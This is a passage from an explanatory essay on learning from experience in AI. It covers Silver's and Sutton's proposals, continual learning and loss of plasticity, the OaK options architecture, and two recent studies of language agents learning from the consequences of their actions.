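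The company does not appear to have made any technical results public. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as having grand ambitions and no product. Its strongest evidence is therefore its founders' earlier work, which supports the thesis less than it appears to. Three of the six people who joined in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of top professionals, but AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games. AlphaGo Zero is a better precedent because it learned without human games, though it was given the exact rules of Go.

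A learner that starts without text faces the full burden of exploration, which Jiang calls the exploration tax. A simulation with a good curriculum could make this burden manageable, but someone has to decide what the simulated world contains, how it behaves and what earns a reward, and each decision can reintroduce human knowledge.

A simulator built from human knowledge could limit what an agent discovers, so the ceiling argument would apply to it as it does to human text. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and few suspected the bacterium that causes many of them. A simulated stomach built from the medical knowledge of 1975 would not have included that bacterium. An agent could have tried a billion treatments in it without learning that antibiotics can cure ulcers.

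The argument is much weaker where people know the rules but not their consequences, as in Go and mathematics. Parts of physics and chemistry are similar, although working out a large molecule's behaviour from the laws of physics can take too much computation. Ineffable could also have a language model write the simulations, as OMNI-EPIC does, but the learner would then depend indirectly on human text.

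To support the 2025 argument, Ineffable would need a learner that started without human data, trained in simulation and then succeeded at something outside it, such as finding a material that works in a laboratory. A win at another game with exact rules would add little to what AlphaGo Zero established. The learner should also beat a pretrained model given the same computing power and simulations, because otherwise the result might show only that the simulations were good.

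### Oak Lab's case against synthetic data

Sutton objects to worlds that people build, although he doesn't direct this objection at Silver. In Sequoia's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the program that generates it can only represent a small world. The real world contains friction, worn motors and other people's thoughts. Under his big world hypothesis, an agent can only approximate the world, so it has to keep adjusting its approximations to the part of the world it is in. The world also contains other agents, and two agents of equal complexity can't hold complete models of each other.

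Javed added that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. His example was a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. A developer training it on synthetic data would need experts to work out what the right data was, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that a developer can compare two datasets by how much each lowers the model's loss. Javed asked in reply who would generate the data if all the engineers went on holiday.

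This argument is good against today's methods but weaker against synthetic data in general. In *Absolute Zero*, for example, engineers don't have to write or choose each exercise. The argument will also weaken as AI systems do more of the engineers' work. Sutton's point about small worlds is harder to answer, because a machine-written simulation can leave out something important as easily as a human-written one.

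Huang also said that many of the newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed responded by asking how many engineers it took to build those simulators, and how often they had to correct them after the cars met something unexpected. He wants agents to learn from simulators they build themselves, because an agent that keeps learning can correct its own model when a prediction fails.

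Sutton and Javed are more tolerant of human data than Sutton sounded in his interview with Patel. Sutton says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and Javed accepts as much pretraining as anyone wants. They object to freezing the weights afterwards. Javed counts two products of the coding company Cursor as continual learners because their weights change in response to use. But as he understands it, Cursor pools many users' data for each update, so a user can't teach her own copy something specific.

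### What goes wrong when a network keeps learning

Training an ordinary neural network on one new example at a time soon damages what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's remedy is to have the network learn a separate step size for each weight. The step size sets how far the weight moves in response to an error, so the same error signal moves a weight with a step size of 0.1 a thousand times as far as one with a step size of 0.0001. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a strange example would leave most of what the network has learned intact.

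Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell apart two kinds of photograph, then two different kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. In a 2023 preprint of the work, they reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. The pairs weren't getting harder, so the drop meant the network had become worse at learning.

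Training starts with random weights, which give the units inside a network a variety of responses to build on. Over a long run, that variety runs out. Some units stop responding to anything, and others grow so alike that they add nothing. Continual backpropagation, the researchers' remedy, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. It keeps a running score for each unit:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

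Here $h_i$ is the unit's current activity, the $w_{ik}$ are the weights on its connections to the next layer, and $\eta$ is a number just below 1 that makes the score change slowly. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its connections to the next layer are weak. The algorithm gives a low-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's current output. It also protects new units from replacement for a period, because they would otherwise have the lowest scores and be replaced next. In a layer of 2,000 units with a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, the algorithm replaces one unit every 50 steps.

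With this change, the networks kept learning through the whole sequence of photographs. The method also helped a simulated robot walk on a floor whose slipperiness kept changing. But in 2025, some of the same researchers found that replacing individual weights preserved plasticity better than replacing whole units when a network was small or used layer normalisation, a standard component of language models.

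The *Nature* study is strong evidence that the problem exists and that fresh randomness helps. It doesn't test Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable", because a network can remain able to learn the next pair of photographs while forgetting all the earlier ones. Sutton hopes to combine the two remedies over the next couple of years. Javed doesn't think a developer could simply apply them to an existing language model. The new algorithms learn how fast each weight should change while they learn everything else, so training would have to start from scratch.

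### How an OaK agent would set itself subtasks

Continual learning is only an early step in Oak Lab's plan. Its intended architecture, OaK, takes its name from "options and knowledge". An option is a learned skill together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to a door and stopping when one gets there. Suppose a kitchen robot earns its main reward for clean plates. An OaK agent in its place would repeat these steps:

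1. It forms features, which are patterns that its network learns to detect. One might be active whenever the tap is running.
2. It picks some features that seem important and sets itself the subtask of making each one active.
3. It learns an option for each subtask by trial and error, so it becomes able to start the tap from anywhere in the kitchen.
4. It learns a model of each option, which predicts how much reward the option will bring and what situation it will end in.
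5. It plans with these models, then keeps the features that proved useful for planning and replaces others.

The subtasks don't ignore the main reward. In earlier work, Sutton and colleagues defined a subtask by a return that, leaving out discounting, looks like this:

$$G_i=r_1+\dots+r_\tau+v(s_\tau)+\kappa\,x_i(s_\tau)$$

The $r$ terms are the ordinary rewards the agent collects before it stops at time $\tau$, $v(s_\tau)$ is its estimate of the reward still to come, $x_i$ is the feature, and $\kappa$ is the size of the bonus for attaining it. If the bonus is 3, turning the handle uses 1 point of energy, and hitting the tap with a pan does 5 points of damage, then turning the handle is worth 2 and hitting the tap is worth −2, so the robot learns to turn the handle.

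Options greatly reduce the number of sequences a planner has to consider. If the robot has five possible movements and needs 400 of them to wash a plate, there are about $10^{280}$ possible sequences, but if it has five options and needs four of them, there are 625. Sutton's example is a plane trip to another city, which nobody plans muscle by muscle. DeepMind's MuZero, which Silver helped to build, learned a model of each game it played and used it to search ahead. It is a counterexample to Sutton's claim that no existing system learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he allows that there may be one. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

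Self-set subtasks resemble curiosity in that the robot practises, unasked, something with no immediate use, much as an infant might shake a rattle until she can do it at will. They differ in that the bonus depends on attaining the feature, not on learning. Once the robot can start the tap every time and predict exactly what will happen, it still gets the bonus of 3. A reward of Schmidhuber's kind would have fallen to zero by then, and the robot would have moved on to the oven. An OaK agent might also never set itself the subtask of finding out what an unlabelled switch does, because it has no feature for a result it has never seen.

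The two ideas would fit together easily because the agent already predicts the result of each option. Its designers could reward it for improving those predictions and use that reward to guide what it practises. Sutton told Patel that he wants some reward of this kind.

Oak Lab aims to build a model with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current memory technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. He also expects results to get worse before they get better. That is reasonable for a new approach, but it means outsiders could learn little from a few years of poor results. A smaller, more informative test would be to run an agent on a single stream of experience for months, then check whether the skills it had invented helped it learn an unfamiliar task faster than a copy that had to plan in single movements. Success would support the claim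 that agents can keep improving from their own data. To show that agents can surpass human knowledge, one would have to discover something people didn't know.

### Early Experience: learning from actions an expert did not take

Zhang and colleagues address a practical obstacle to the era of experience, the lack of a reliable reward in many environments. A website, for example, may accept a form without indicating whether the entries were right. Developers therefore usually train agents for these environments to imitate expert demonstrations. The demonstrations show only the results of the expert's actions, so the agent learns little about what to do after its own first mistake.

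For each situation in the demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues have the language model propose several alternative actions. The researchers carry out each one and record what the environment returns, such as an error message after an invalid date. No one scores the outcomes. The researchers then use the records in one of two ways.

In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the results:

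$$L=-\sum\log p(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $s'$ the text that came back. This is the pretraining loss with consequences in place of human writing. It partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models predict what people will say and not what will happen. Afterwards, the model trains on the expert's actions as usual.

In self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, then explains in writing why the expert's action was better. Suppose a shopper wants a shirt for under $20, and the model clicks on a red one for $30 where the expert chose a blue one for $15. The model would explain that the red shirt is over budget. It then trains to produce both the explanation and the expert's action. The aim is for it to apply the same principle to other purchases.

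These are the results for the largest of the three models in the main comparison, which has 8 billion weights. All figures are percentages, and all except the search questions are success rates:

| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
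| Trip planning (TravelPlanner) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Software tools (BFCLv3) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Search questions (SearchQA) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Other websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

World modelling and self-reflection both beat imitation alone on every benchmark, but most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised the average score by 29 points. The agent's own experience added another 5 points with world modelling or 7 with self-reflection. Experience also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In the shopping task, models that learned from experience and an eighth of the demonstrations did better than one that imitated all of them. In unfamiliar settings, the household agent trained only by imitation fell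 from 80.5% to 63.3%, while the world-modelling agent fell only to 78.1%.

A control experiment suggests that seeing the consequences of alternative actions matters. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its shopping score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Explanations based on observed results raised it to 58.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on three benchmarks that do provide a reward. Models trained on early experience first did better than those trained only by imitation. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning did worst, and their training was erratic. This agrees with the evidence on coverage and suggests that doing without demonstrations altogether is risky.

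Both methods treat the expert's actions as the standard. World modelling ends with the model imitating the expert, and in self-reflection the model explains why the expert was right, even when its own action would also have worked. Zhang and colleagues noticed that self-reflection benefits less from a large number of alternatives, partly because some of them also succeed. If an alternative were better than the expert's choice, the model would still learn to argue against that alternative. The model also samples alternatives without regard to what it is unsure of, and it tries them only in situations that the expert reached.

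Early Experience is good evidence that agents can learn from consequences without a reward, which broadens what Silver and Sutton proposed. To support their larger claim, the method would have to keep working when the agent chose its own situations, and produce an agent that outperformed the experts who supplied the demonstrations.

### Passing lessons on to new tasks

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) examines whether a language model can turn its attempts at some tasks into advice that helps with others. One model, the actor, attempts a small batch of tasks. Another, the reflector, reads the record of those attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions. The actor then tries new tasks of the same kind, once each, and the cycle repeats ten times. The actor's weights never change, so everything it learns has to fit in the instructions.

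Shalev and colleagues trained the reflector by reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to how well the actor did when it repeated the same batch with the new instructions. They then tested it on kinds of task that were not in its training. In one, the actor had to cool an object and put it somewhere. With the reflector reading three attempts in each cycle, the actor succeeded 13.3% of the time using the original instructions, 42.4% using an untrained reflector's best instructions, and 49.2% using the trained reflector's best. In a task that involved moving two objects, the figures were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%.

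Some of the gain over the original instructions may be luck, because scores vary by chance and the researchers report the best of ten sets of instructions from each run. On the two-object task, the original instructions averaged 27.7% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so testing the original instructions ten times and reporting the best score would give about 38%, which is more than the untrained reflector scored. This objection doesn't apply to the cooling task, where the same calculation gives only 20%. The comparison between the trained and untrained reflectors is also fair, since both had ten chances.

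Shalev and colleagues trained a reflector on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon puzzles, and tested it on household chores. When it read five attempts per cycle, it beat the untrained reflector on four of six kinds of chore and raised the success rate on heating objects from 21.9% to 40.6%. When it read three, it did worse than the untrained reflector on all six. They suggest that smaller batches made training harder because they contained fewer successes.

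The reflector selects what to record from the system's experience, but not what the system tries next. The system also relies on a fixed set of test tasks to pick the best instructions, and Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that such a set may not exist in real settings. An agent that learned continuously, as Silver and Sutton propose, would have to find out for itself whether its latest lesson had improved it.
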